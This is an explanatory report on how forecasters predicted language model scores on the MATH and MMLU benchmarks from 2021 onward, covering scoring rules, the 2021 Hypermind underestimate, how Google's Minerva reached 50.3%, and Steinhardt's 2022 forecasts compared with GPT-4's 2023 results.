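# Forecasts of language model benchmark scores and how they turned out, 2021 to 2026

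## What MATH and MMLU test, and how a forecast of a score is judged

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to score AI models, including language models such as those behind ChatGPT. Since 2021, professional forecasters, online crowds and AI experts have predicted how well language models would score on particular benchmarks by particular dates. Many predictions were far too low, some were close and a few were too high.

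The best-known forecasting error dates from 2021, when forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, expected the top score on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, to be 12.7% in June 2022. The actual top score was 50.3%. How serious that error was depends on what MATH tests and how much uncertainty the forecasters expressed.

Most early forecasting rounds covered MATH and MMLU, a much broader exam of school, university and professional knowledge. Dan Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley, was lead author on both.

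### MATH

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school contests, 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. The first questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1. Questions from the AIME, an exam for pupils who did well in earlier rounds, are level 5.

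In one sample MATH problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the question is how many different groups of two he can choose. Two yellows make one group, and picking two different colours out of four makes six more, so the answer is 7. MATH is not multiple choice, so a model has to produce the 7 itself. A program then compares the final answer with the stored one, accepting different ways of writing the same answer, such as 0.5 and 1/2. The working isn't graded, so a model can get the point with faulty reasoning, and the paper shows an example of this.

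The best model at release scored 6.9%. It managed around 15% on the easiest level and 4% on the hardest.

To compare models with people, the team gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right. The others got 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18, and one of the two who got 18 (90%) had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The comparison is rough because a score of 40% on 20 problems has a sampling error of about 11 percentage points. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, most college-educated adults would get well under half of MATH right. That is plausible, but this sample can't confirm it, since five of the six students got more than half right.

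Adding parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, had been improving language models on most text tasks, but it barely helped on MATH. A version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters scored 6.9%, against 5.4% for a version one fifteenth of the size. At that rate, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 1.3 percentage points, so going from 6.9% to 40% would take about 26 tenfold increases. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly estimated that a score of 40% would require around 10^35 parameters. GPT-3, the largest model they tried, had 1.75 × 10^11. They concluded that big gains on MATH would need new algorithms.

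This statement was about the effect of size with everything else held fixed, and the same experiments hinted at another way to raise scores. After extra training on mathematics exercises, a model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, slightly above the 5.2% of a model 130 times larger without that training. Writing out the working did not yet help. Asking the best model for a full solution before the final answer lowered its score from 6.9% to 5.3%, perhaps because early mistakes led to errors in later steps.

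Researchers now call such written intermediate steps a chain of thought, and writing them became far more useful as models improved. A reasoning model is one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to work through long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 was the first, in September 2024.

### MMLU

For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had students gather 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, including law, anatomy, marketing and world religions, at levels from elementary school to professional. In one statistics question, Jonathan scores at the 90th percentile on an exam, the teacher adds five points to everyone's score, and the test-taker must pick Jonathan's new percentile. The correct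 answer is still the 90th, because nobody's rank has changed.

Every MMLU question has four options, so blind guessing gets 25%. Untrained people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, got 34.5%. The paper estimates expert accuracy at 89.8%, but nobody took the whole test to produce that figure. It is based on the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile of the underlying exams, about 87% for medical licensing, and on educated guesses where there was no data. A model that scores 89.8% therefore matches a composite of strong candidates, each in their own field.

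Model size helped much more on MMLU than on MATH. Versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters scored about 25%, no better than chance, while the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. Anyone extrapolating from model size in 2021 would have expected decent progress on MMLU and almost none on MATH. But one jump is weak evidence of a trend, and Hendrycks and colleagues were unsure whether larger models alone would solve MMLU, partly because little text exists on its more obscure subjects.

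### What a question about a score has to settle

A usable forecasting question needs a date, rules for which models and aids count, and someone to decide doubtful cases. "How good will AI be at MATH next year?" is too vague to score. Settling a question by its stated rules is called resolution. Forecasters usually have to predict the state of the art, which is the best score reported for any eligible model by the date.

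For MATH, the Hypermind questions of 2021 had these rules, and the forecasting site Metaculus later copied them:

- The answer is the highest score on record by 30 June of the year in question.
- A model may learn from anything except the test problems, and may write out its working.
- The developer need not release the model, but has to report the score in a paper or through an official channel such as a company blog.
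- Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley machine learning professor who commissioned the forecasts, rules on unclear cases.

The MMLU questions had a stricter rule about training, which excluded any model trained specifically on MMLU data. Steinhardt later entered forecasts too, so he was both competing and judging the results, though most cases require little interpretation.

The Metaculus wording for MATH did not mention calculators or code, so two forecasters with the same view of the technology could give quite different numbers depending on whether they assumed these were allowed. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs, and a reader of Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) asked why that shouldn't count. Another commenter, who had helped to collect the human scores, replied that the designers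 had assumed no calculator. With one, a model can solve many AIME problems by trying a thousand candidate answers until one fits, and the test then measures the ability to set up a simple script. The same commenter had no objection to calculators on MMLU, since many of its source exams allow them.

Who is forecasting also matters. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, usually from geopolitical tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which describes a 2022 tournament that included both superforecasters and domain experts, states that this record covers short time horizons. Organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. An online crowd is whoever takes part on a site such as Metaculus, which combines their forecasts into a community forecast.

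The date of a forecast also matters when judging it. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) is a Metaculus question that opened in December 2021 and closed on 1 January 2025. The community forecast ended at 95%, and the result was 94.8%. But the 76 participants could revise their numbers as new models came out, so the final forecast is little evidence of what they expected three years earlier.

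### Medians, intervals and percentiles

Forecasters on these questions mostly give a probability distribution over possible scores. The median of the distribution is the score they think the result is equally likely to be above or below. A group's median forecast is the middle one of its members' forecasts. A 90% credible interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the result, usually from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the distribution.

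The outcome percentile is the share of the forecast distribution that lies below the actual result. Suppose a forecaster has a median of 30% and a 90% interval from 15% to 60%. A result of 30% would be at the 50th percentile, and a result of 60% would be at the 95th, meaning the forecaster had allowed only a 5% chance of anything higher. A percentile above 50 means the forecast was too low. Steinhardt reported that the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he had been slightly too high on MATH and somewhat too low on MMLU.

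Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the result about nine times in ten, and the results are spread evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts. In Steinhardt's experience, novices tend to make their intervals too narrow. But calibration is hard to establish from a handful of benchmarks. If two questions were independent, both results would fall outside a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals only once in a hundred tries. MATH and MMLU are not independent, because a single strong model can raise both scores, so missing on both is weaker evidence of bad calibration than it would be for independent questions.

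### Paying for honest probabilities

Rewarding calibration alone isn't enough, because a forecaster who always repeats the historical average can be well calibrated but useless. Platforms therefore use scoring rules, which turn a forecast and a result into points. The choice of rule affects what forecasters have an incentive to report.

Zhang and Ding, in *Scoring Rules*, a text for a forecasting course, start with a rule that rewards exaggeration, though it looks fair. A forecaster states a probability p and receives p points if the event happens and 1 − p if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance that a model will pass 40% on MATH by June. Given that belief, stating 60% earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while stating 100% earns 0.60.

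The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, removes that incentive. It is a penalty of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For the same forecaster, with the same 60% belief, the averages are:

| Stated probability | Points under the naive rule (higher is better) | Brier penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.24 |
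| 80% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The average Brier penalty is smallest when the forecaster states 60%, the probability they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the general definition of a proper scoring rule. If S(P, Q) is the average penalty of a forecaster who believes Q and states P, the rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q.

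Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The penalty is 1.2 points if p was 30%, 2.3 if it was 10%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. The Brier penalty for a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1, so the logarithmic rule punishes forecasters much more for giving a very low probability to something that then happens. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. Zhang and Ding say that Metaculus adjusts its version to reward people for being more accurate than the rest of the community.

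A benchmark score is a number, so a rule for yes-or-no events needs extending. The continuous ranked probability score does this by applying the Brier penalty at every possible threshold and adding up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gives to a result of x or lower, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the actual result y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. If a forecaster puts all their probability on 13% and the result is 50%, the penalty is 37, the distance in points. If they split it evenly between 13% and 50%, the penalty is 9.25. Hedging would have given a worse score if the result had been 13%, since the split forecast would still get a penalty of 9.25 and the single guess would get 0.

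Under all of these rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But different rules can rank two flawed forecasters differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this can happen even with unlimited data. A ranking of forecasters on benchmark questions therefore depends partly on which rule is used.

### Why 13 points are not always 13 points

Comparing misses across benchmarks raises a further problem, because a percentage point does not represent the same progress everywhere on the scale. Going from 7% to 20% nearly triples the number of problems a model can solve. Going from 50% to 63% adds about a quarter. A common remedy is to convert each score p, as a fraction between 0 and 1, into log-odds:

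log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, a rise from 7% to 20% counts more than twice as much as a rise from 50% to 63%, though both are 13 points. The first goes from −2.59 to −1.39, a gain of 1.20, and the second goes from 0 to 0.53. The scale is symmetrical, so a rise from 80% to 93%, which cuts wrong answers from 20% to 7%, is also a gain of 1.20.

MMLU fits the formula less well than MATH, because a model that knows nothing still gets 25% by guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores k + 0.25(1 − k), so GPT-3's 43.9% corresponds to knowing only about 25% of them. Log-odds can also mislead near the top of the scale. A rise from 98% to 99% is 0.70 in log-odds, more than a rise from 50% to 63%, but on a test like MMLU, where some of the official answers are wrong, a one-point difference may have nothing to do with ability. Researchers call a benchmark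 saturated when its top scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between models.

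## The 2021 Hypermind forecasts and the scores of June 2022

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned a contest on Hypermind with six questions about AI, funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Steinhardt reported the first forecasts that August in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), on his blog Bounded Regret. Two questions were about how much computing power countries and companies would use for AI experiments. The other four were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 and adversarial CIFAR-10. The last two are tests of computer vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in a video, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a model still recognises small pictures that someone has altered slightly to fool it.

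For each benchmark, forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They could enter until the end of September 2021, nine months before the first of these dates and almost four years before the last.

Hypermind offered modest prizes of $5,000 per question, divided among four dates, with more for the later ones. Across all six questions, the prizes totaled $3,000 for 2022 and rose to $12,000 for 2025. If Hypermind split the 2022 money evenly, the prize money for the June 2022 MATH forecast was about $500. Between 60 and 70 people took part in each benchmark question, so this averaged seven or eight dollars per person.

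The table compares Hypermind's combined forecast with the scores of June 2022. A plus sign means that the result was higher than the forecast.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Miss in percentage points | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |

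The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, and the two vision results fell inside. If the forecasters were calibrated and the four questions were independent, two or more results would fall outside about one time in twenty. The MATH and MMLU questions weren't independent, but different models set the two records. DeepMind's Chinchilla set the MMLU record in March 2022, and Google's Minerva set the MATH record.

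Steinhardt found the CIFAR-10 result somewhat worrying. It was the only score below its forecast and the only one that measured robustness, so he took it as a sign that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties lagged. One benchmark is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since the score missed its forecast by 3.8 points, well within the range the forecasters had allowed for.

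### What the forecasters expected by 2025

Steinhardt thought the MATH forecasts were bold at the time, though the 12.7% now looks low. The best score then was 6.9%, and the crowd's medians for later years were 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt, a co-author of the benchmark, had expected it to stay hard for some time. He wrote that a system solving more than half the problems would impress him, and that he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. Extending the crowd's trend gave 80% by about 2028, which, he wrote, "still just seems wild to me". He assumed the forecasters were right and shifted his own expectations towards theirs.

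The forecast yearly gains grow in percentage points, at about 6, 8, 10 and 21, but are much closer to constant in log-odds, at 0.67, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.88. The crowd's forecast was therefore roughly what steady progress in log-odds would give, with some extra speed at the end. Forecasters expected the score to rise from 6.9% to 52% over four years, a gain of 2.68 in log-odds. Almost all of that gain came in the first year, with the score reaching 50.3% by June 2022, a gain of 2.61.

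The progress forecasters expected on MMLU is harder to work out because sources disagree about the starting score. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 43.9% for the largest GPT-3. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who entered the contest and published his reasoning, gave the 2021 state of the art as 49.8% without naming the model. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* reproduces the contest's rule, which excluded models trained specifically on MMLU data but not models with extra training on other sets of questions. GPT-3 was therefore eligible, but the right starting score is 49.8% unless the model that achieved it was trained specifically on MMLU data.

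Forecasters expected a score of 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%, so they were 10.4 points too low. They expected a gain of 7.3 points over a starting score of 49.8%, or 13.2 points over 43.9%, and the actual gains were 17.7 and 23.6 points.

Models can get some MMLU questions right by guessing, which makes the forecast's miss look a little smaller than it was. After a correction for guessing, the forecast corresponds to knowing 43% of the answers and the result to knowing 57%. This correction increases the miss from 0.44 to 0.56 in log-odds. The MATH miss was still about three and a half times as large as that.

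### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved, which Steinhardt says was a coincidence. In *Minerva* (2022), Dyer and Gur-Ari, two of the model's developers, credit the result to a combination of mathematical training data, large scale and better ways of getting answers out of a model. The full paper, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), includes enough intermediate scores to show where most of the gain came from.

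The starting point was PaLM, a general language model that Google had already trained. Its largest version had 540 billion parameters and scored 8.8% on MATH, less than two points above the old record, although it was 360 times as large as the GPT-2 model that held the record.

Google then made Minerva by training PaLM further on 118 gigabytes of technical text. About half of it came from 1.2 million scientific papers and the rest from web pages containing mathematics. The usual software for cleaning web text removes much of the notation, so x² might become x2. The Minerva team kept the formulas in the typesetting code that mathematicians use, so the model could learn to read and write them. The extra training took 29 days for the largest model on a big cluster of Google's chips, and its score on MATH rose to 33.6%.

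To get the model to write out its working, the team put four MATH problems with full solutions before each new problem. In one of them, Terrell usually lifts two 20-pound weights 12 times, and the task is to find how many times he must lift two 15-pound weights to lift the same total. The solution divides the usual total of 480 pounds by the 30 pounds of each new lift to get 16. The model continues in the same style, writing a chain of thought before its final answer.

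The paper doesn't show how much these worked examples added to Minerva's score, because it doesn't compare results on MATH with and without them. By themselves, they can't have added much, since the smallest PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, scored only 1.5% with the same four examples. After the extra mathematical training, that model became the smallest Minerva and scored 14.1%.

The last step was majority voting. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give a different solution each time it answers. The team had the largest Minerva write 64 solutions to every problem and took the most common final answer. In the marble problem, where the right answer is 7, if 24 of the 64 solutions end in 7 and the other 40 are scattered over 5, 6, 8, 9 and 15, the vote picks 7, even though any single solution is more likely to be wrong than right. Voting works because mistakes tend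 to lead to many different answers, while correct solutions all lead to the same one. It fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. The method needs no answer key or human help, and it raised the score from 33.6% to 50.3%.

| Stage | MATH score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best published score before Minerva | 6.9% | | |
| PaLM with 540 billion parameters | 8.8% | 1.9 | 0.26 |
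| After further training on technical text | 33.6% | 24.8 | 1.66 |
| With a majority vote over 64 solutions | 50.3% | 16.7 | 0.69 |

Training on technical text produced the largest gain on either scale. Even without voting, the score of 33.6% would have been almost 21 points above the forecast. The smallest Minerva, with less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, would also have beaten the forecast, scoring 14.1% with a single answer and 25.4% with voting. Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated that reaching 40% through size alone would take 10^35 parameters, but the middle-sized Minerva reached 43.4% with 62 billion parameters and voting. They were right that progress would need something besides size, but they didn't foresee how soon it would come or that it would consist mostly of better data.

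By contrast, further training on the benchmark's own training problems did not help Minerva. The smallest version's score fell slightly, from 14.1% to between 12.9% and 13.4% depending on the setup. The same training raised the smallest PaLM's score from 1.5% to 5.6%. Minerva had apparently already learned what these problems could teach from its broader training on mathematical text.

The Minerva team checked whether the 62-billion-parameter model had memorised answers from its training data. If it had, the forecasters would have been wrong about the score but not about the model's mathematical ability. The team took 100 problems that the model had solved with especially large majorities, searched the mathematical web pages in the training data for similar passages, and read the 250 closest matches. None contained the problems. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 solved problems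 and found no clear drop in accuracy. These samples are small, but memorised answers would be unlikely to be right after the numbers changed.

The same model sometimes reached correct answers by bad reasoning. In a hand check of 100 problems, this was true of about 8% of its correct answers overall and 30% at the hardest level. If the largest model had the same overall rate, it solved around 46% of the problems with sound reasoning, which is still far above the forecast of 12.7%.

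### The score on 29 June

The day before Minerva came out, the best published score on MATH was still the 6.9% reported in the original paper of March 2021. If the question had resolved then, the forecast would have been 5.8 points too high.

The 6.9% figure excludes work by Iddo Drori and colleagues, who in 2021 had a model write programs to solve mathematics problems. Minerva had no calculator or other tools, and its developers consider code generation a complementary approach.

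The published record was also well behind what existing models could do. The Minerva team tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, and it scored 19.1%. Anyone with access to that model could have beaten the 12.7% forecast before the deadline, but no such result was on record. A reader of Google's announcement noticed something similar when comparing MATH with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The previous best on GSM8K already came from PaLM with a form of majority voting, and Minerva raised it only from 74.5% to 78.5%, whereas the previous best on MATH came from a small 2019 model. So part of the jump on MATH came from researchers applying recent methods to a benchmark they had neglected.

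This makes the June 2022 question partly about publication. Someone who understood the technology perfectly would still have had to guess whether a large lab would take on MATH within nine months and publish by the deadline. A sensible forecast might have had two peaks, one near 7% if nobody tried and a broad one much higher up if somebody did. A median of 12.7% isn't absurd for such a forecast, but the forecasters put too little probability on the upper peak.

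The timing also explains the error in only the first of the four forecasts. If Google had waited a day, the 2022 result would have been 6.9%, but Google's score would still have exceeded the forecasts of 21% for 2023 and 31% for 2024 the next day.

### Were the forecasters weak or constrained?

Steinhardt raised several possible excuses for the forecasters, including low pay, which averaged about $20 per person for each benchmark and date. In a later comment, he wrote that the Hypermind forecasters seemed either not to be especially good at AI questions or not to be trying hard enough. The prize structure may have made this worse. Lifland complained during the contest that forecasters hardly discussed their reasoning, because the prize pool was fixed and helping a rival could reduce their own winnings. As a result, little is known about how the forecasters arrived at their numbers.

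Another excuse was that Hypermind's interface limited how spread out a forecast could be, by an amount that differed from question to question. Lifland objected to this in 2021, before anyone knew the results. He wanted to make all his forecasts substantially wider and told readers to focus mainly on the medians. Steinhardt likewise warned that the crowd's range for MATH in 2025, roughly 40% to 60%, might be artificially narrow.

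The cap probably mattered more for MMLU than for MATH. A forecaster with a median of 57.1% on MMLU would have needed a 90% interval of about 46% to 67.5% to just include the result, assuming equal spread in log-odds on both sides. That is an ordinary amount of uncertainty, whereas the interval for MATH would have had to run from 2% to 50%. After the results, Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that a freer interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his interval. For MATH, he hadn't used the maximum spread available. With a more flexible tool he would probably have given more weight to high scores, but he was 90% sure that the result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

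There is also some evidence that Lifland's ranges were too narrow even without a cap. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, he reviewed his record on Metaculus, which lets people combine several curves into one forecast. On questions with numerical answers, too many results had landed where he thought them least likely, and he concluded that his tails were too short on average. A cap on the spread also doesn't explain a low median.

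Lifland's forecasts are a fair test of whether better forecasters would have done better. He was ninth on the overall Metaculus leaderboard at the time and first on INFER, another forecasting site, although he has pointed out that he isn't officially a superforecaster. He expected less progress on MATH and MMLU than the Hypermind crowd did. He called MATH extremely challenging, and thought Steinhardt was deferring too much to a crowd that anyone could join. He finished 70th of 146 in the contest's 2022 round, slightly above average, because most of the others had missed as badly as he had.

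Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. They were well paid by the hour and used a different tool, which didn't limit the shape of the distribution. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given about a three in four chance that the record would still be below that level in 2026. Minerva reached it four years early. Samotsvety's median for 2026 must therefore have been below 50.3%, whereas the Hypermind crowd had expected 52% in 2025.

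Samotsvety's forecast is the best evidence against blaming Hypermind for the crowd's errors, since neither low pay nor the interface can explain why Samotsvety was wrong too. The forecast isn't fully independent of Lifland's, because he belonged to the group. But both attempts to find more skilled forecasters produced forecasts that were further off than the crowd's.

### What machine learning researchers expected

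Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse. Nobody had collected researchers' predictions in advance, so his evidence was anecdotal. He had expected slower progress than the crowd, yet he considered himself somewhat more bullish than most of his colleagues, and some of his students thought he was much more bullish. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because the problems were far beyond what models could do.

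Dyer and Gur-Ari give some support from outside Berkeley, writing that people often believed mathematical reasoning would require major advances in model design, access to tools such as a program interpreter, or an even deeper change of approach. They had just beaten a record, which gave them a reason to stress how hard everyone thought it was. But the estimate of 10^35 parameters was published before the contest began, so at least one group of researchers saw no easy way to reach 40%.

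Steinhardt acknowledged that none of this was a measured forecast, and he invited researchers who wanted to defend their reputations to register predictions for the following year. Steinhardt (2022) also gave a workshop talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, on what people should and shouldn't conclude from the miss.

### What a better forecast could have used

Most of what went into Minerva didn't exist when the contest closed. The papers that established chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting for language models appeared in 2022, as did PaLM. In September 2021, the main published evidence on having models write out their working was an experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which doing so lowered the scores. Forecasters could hardly have been expected to name the methods that would work.

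Owain Evans, an AI researcher, argued in a comment on the results that forecasters could have noticed how few people had tried to do well on MATH. At the time of the forecasts, the only scores came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 with simple methods. When few approaches have been tried on a test, the next one may do far better, and Evans thought that even a score of 80% should have had more than a 5% chance. He admitted that he was arguing with hindsight. He also suggested looking at what usually happens to a benchmark in the years after its release. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly what later happened on MATH.

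Lifland accepted much of this in his retrospective. He wrote that he had given too little weight to how quickly models tend to reach high scores on new language benchmarks, and cited SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which models outscored people in about a year and a half. He had also underestimated how many easy improvements were left to find once GPT-3 had drawn so many researchers to language models.

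Two examples of fast progress don't establish a base rate, because people remember the benchmarks on which scores rose quickly. Lifland hadn't seen a thorough analysis, and Evans wanted someone to plot the history of many benchmarks. But even a rough guess, such as a one-in-ten chance of a LAMBADA-style jump within the year, would have put a score of 50% inside the forecasters' 90% interval.

A reader argued that AI forecasts in general must underestimate the pace of progress. Lifland was more cautious, because an earlier analysis of Metaculus questions about AI had found weak evidence that the community expected more progress than occurred. He thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh that record. He did revise his own forecasts for the contest's remaining years.

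## Forecasts made in 2022 for MATH and MMLU in 2023, 2024 and 2025

After Minerva, forecasters knew their MATH forecasts had been far too low, but it wasn't obvious how much to raise them. The record had risen 43 points in one step. It might keep rising at that pace, rise more slowly, or stay the same for another year.

Steinhardt had invited researchers to make forecasts, and on 17 July 2022 he published his own for 30 June 2023, with enough of his reasoning to check later. Forecasters on Metaculus and Hypermind predicted the same scores. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and its MMLU counterpart, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), opened on 4 July, four days after Google announced Minerva. Both questions also covered June 2024 and June 2025. Hypermind ran a new round of its contest, which closed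 on 14 August.

### How Steinhardt got to 73% on MATH

Steinhardt's forecast came from a one-hour meeting of his research group. The group listed considerations, looked up facts, made forecasts, discussed them and revised them.

The most detailed part was a list of ways to improve on Minerva, with a rough size for each in percentage points:

- A better way than majority voting to choose among a model's solutions: easily 8, at most 25.
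- Training on more mathematical text: about 5.
- Better chain-of-thought prompting: 3 to 5, possibly 10.
- A better-trained version of PaLM, the model underneath Minerva: about 4, if anyone paid for it.
- A larger model: a couple of points, if anyone built one.
- Cleaner web text: perhaps a little.

The 25 in the first item came from the Minerva paper. The middle-sized Minerva wrote 256 solutions to each problem, and for at least 68% of the problems, at least one solution had the right answer and sound reasoning. Voting among the solutions got only about 43% of the problems right. A perfect method of choosing among them would therefore add 25 points without improving the model.

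The estimate of 4 points for a better-trained PaLM involved more guesswork. DeepMind had found in its Chinchilla work that large models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. Steinhardt estimated that fixing this would help about as much as making PaLM four times bigger. The largest Minerva model was 8.7 times the size of the middle one and scored 7 points higher, so a fourfold increase might add about 4 points.

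He forecast less than the sum of these gains because he expected that some of them wouldn't happen. If a large lab tried to improve on Minerva within the year, his median forecast was a gain of 21 points, to 71%, with a one-in-four chance of a gain below 14 points and a one-in-five chance of a gain above 28.

He then looked at the past rate of gain. The record had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, or by his estimate 2.9 points a month. Another twelve months at that rate would give 85.1%. But on other benchmarks, slower gains had usually followed a huge early one, so he guessed that progress would be 60% as fast, which again gives 71%. The agreement between the two estimates offers only limited support, because the trend had two data points and the 60% was his own judgement. He also considered the kinds of mistakes Minerva made. The group estimated that about 30% of its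 remaining errors were slips in calculation, so fixing those alone would add around 15 points.

Steinhardt also estimated the chance that nobody would publish a better score. He counted six papers since the start of 2019 that had introduced a language model with broadly record-setting results, or about 1.7 a year. If papers arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in a given year is e^(−λ), which is 18% for a rate of 1.7. For papers about mathematics he guessed a rate of 1.1, which gives 33%. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance that neither kind of paper appears. He raised this to 12%, because quiet years in the two fields probably coincide and because a new language model might come out without a MATH score.

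He combined all this by intuition and got a median of 71%, with a 12% chance of a score of 55% or lower. The Metaculus crowd was at 74%, and he remembered forecasting too low before, so he raised his median to 73%. His final forecast had a 10th percentile of 55% and a 90th percentile of 90%.

### How he got to 82% on MMLU

More teams had worked on MMLU than on MATH, and progress had been steadier, so Steinhardt relied more on the trend. The record score had risen from GPT-3's 43.9% in July 2020 to Chinchilla's 67.5% in March 2022, about 1.2 points a month. He assumed three quarters of that pace, or 10.8 points over a year.

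Steinhardt also noticed that 67.5% understated what existing models could do in combination. On the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57, Minerva scored 75.0% with voting and Chinchilla scored 54.9%. A model that matched Minerva on those subjects and Chinchilla on the rest would score (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points higher, or 74.2%. Google had built Minerva and DeepMind had built Chinchilla, and he gave a 65% chance that somebody would combine the two models' strengths within the year.

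Other improvements might add 5 points to the 74.2%, giving 79.2%. Adding the trend of 10.8 points instead gives 85%. He leaned towards 83%, then lowered his forecast to 82% to allow for an 18% chance that no new leading language model would appear.

Adding a year's trend to 74.2% was generous because it counted some progress twice. No model had scored that yet, and building one would have been part of the coming year's progress. If he had added the 10.8 points to the published record instead, he would have got 78.3%, which was further from the actual result.

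### The scores of June 2023

Both results came from OpenAI's GPT-4. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, and a version with extra training in mathematics scored 69.6% on MATH. Plus signs again mark results above the forecast.

| Forecaster | Date of figures | MATH median | Miss in points | MMLU median | Miss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 17 July 2022 | 73% | −3.4 | 82% | +4.4 |
| Metaculus | 17 July 2022 | 74% | −4.4 | about 83% | about +3.4 |
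| Hypermind | Mid-July 2022 | 64.1% | +5.5 | 72.5% | +13.9 |
| Result | 30 June 2023 | 69.6% | | 86.4% | |

The two results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts, well within the range he had allowed for. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. The two sets of forecasts aren't independent, because he had moved his MATH forecast towards Metaculus's. His original MATH forecast of 71% was slightly closer to the result than the adjusted one.

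His guess about the slowdown on MATH was very close. He assumed progress would slow to 60% of its old pace, and it slowed to 55%, with the record rising 19.3 points in the year. He also expected a slowdown on MMLU, but the record rose 18.9 points, faster than the earlier trend.

Two good forecasts don't prove much, especially when both results depended on one model. The MATH result also depended on a single paper, which OpenAI's mathematics team published in May. Google later tested GPT-4 without the extra training on mathematics, and it scored 52.9% on MATH, according to Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023). If the OpenAI paper had come out in July, the record on 30 June might well have been in the low fifties, below Steinhardt's 10th percentile. He conceded that even with hindsight it wasn't obvious that GPT-4 would come out in time and that someone would also train it further on mathematics.

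### Why Hypermind missed on MMLU again

Hypermind's forecasters could still submit forecasts for four weeks after Steinhardt published his reasoning. He had said their July median of 72.5% was too low, because combining the strengths of Minerva and Chinchilla would already give 74.2%. He reported that the actual score was still far outside their final distribution. In log-odds, the July median was 0.88 too low, twice the size of Hypermind's MMLU error the year before.

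GPT-4 made the error large, but the median forecast of 72.5% would have been too low without it. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 75.2% in October 2022, two months after the contest closed. The forecast implied a gain of 5 points in a year, when the record had been rising by about 14 points a year.

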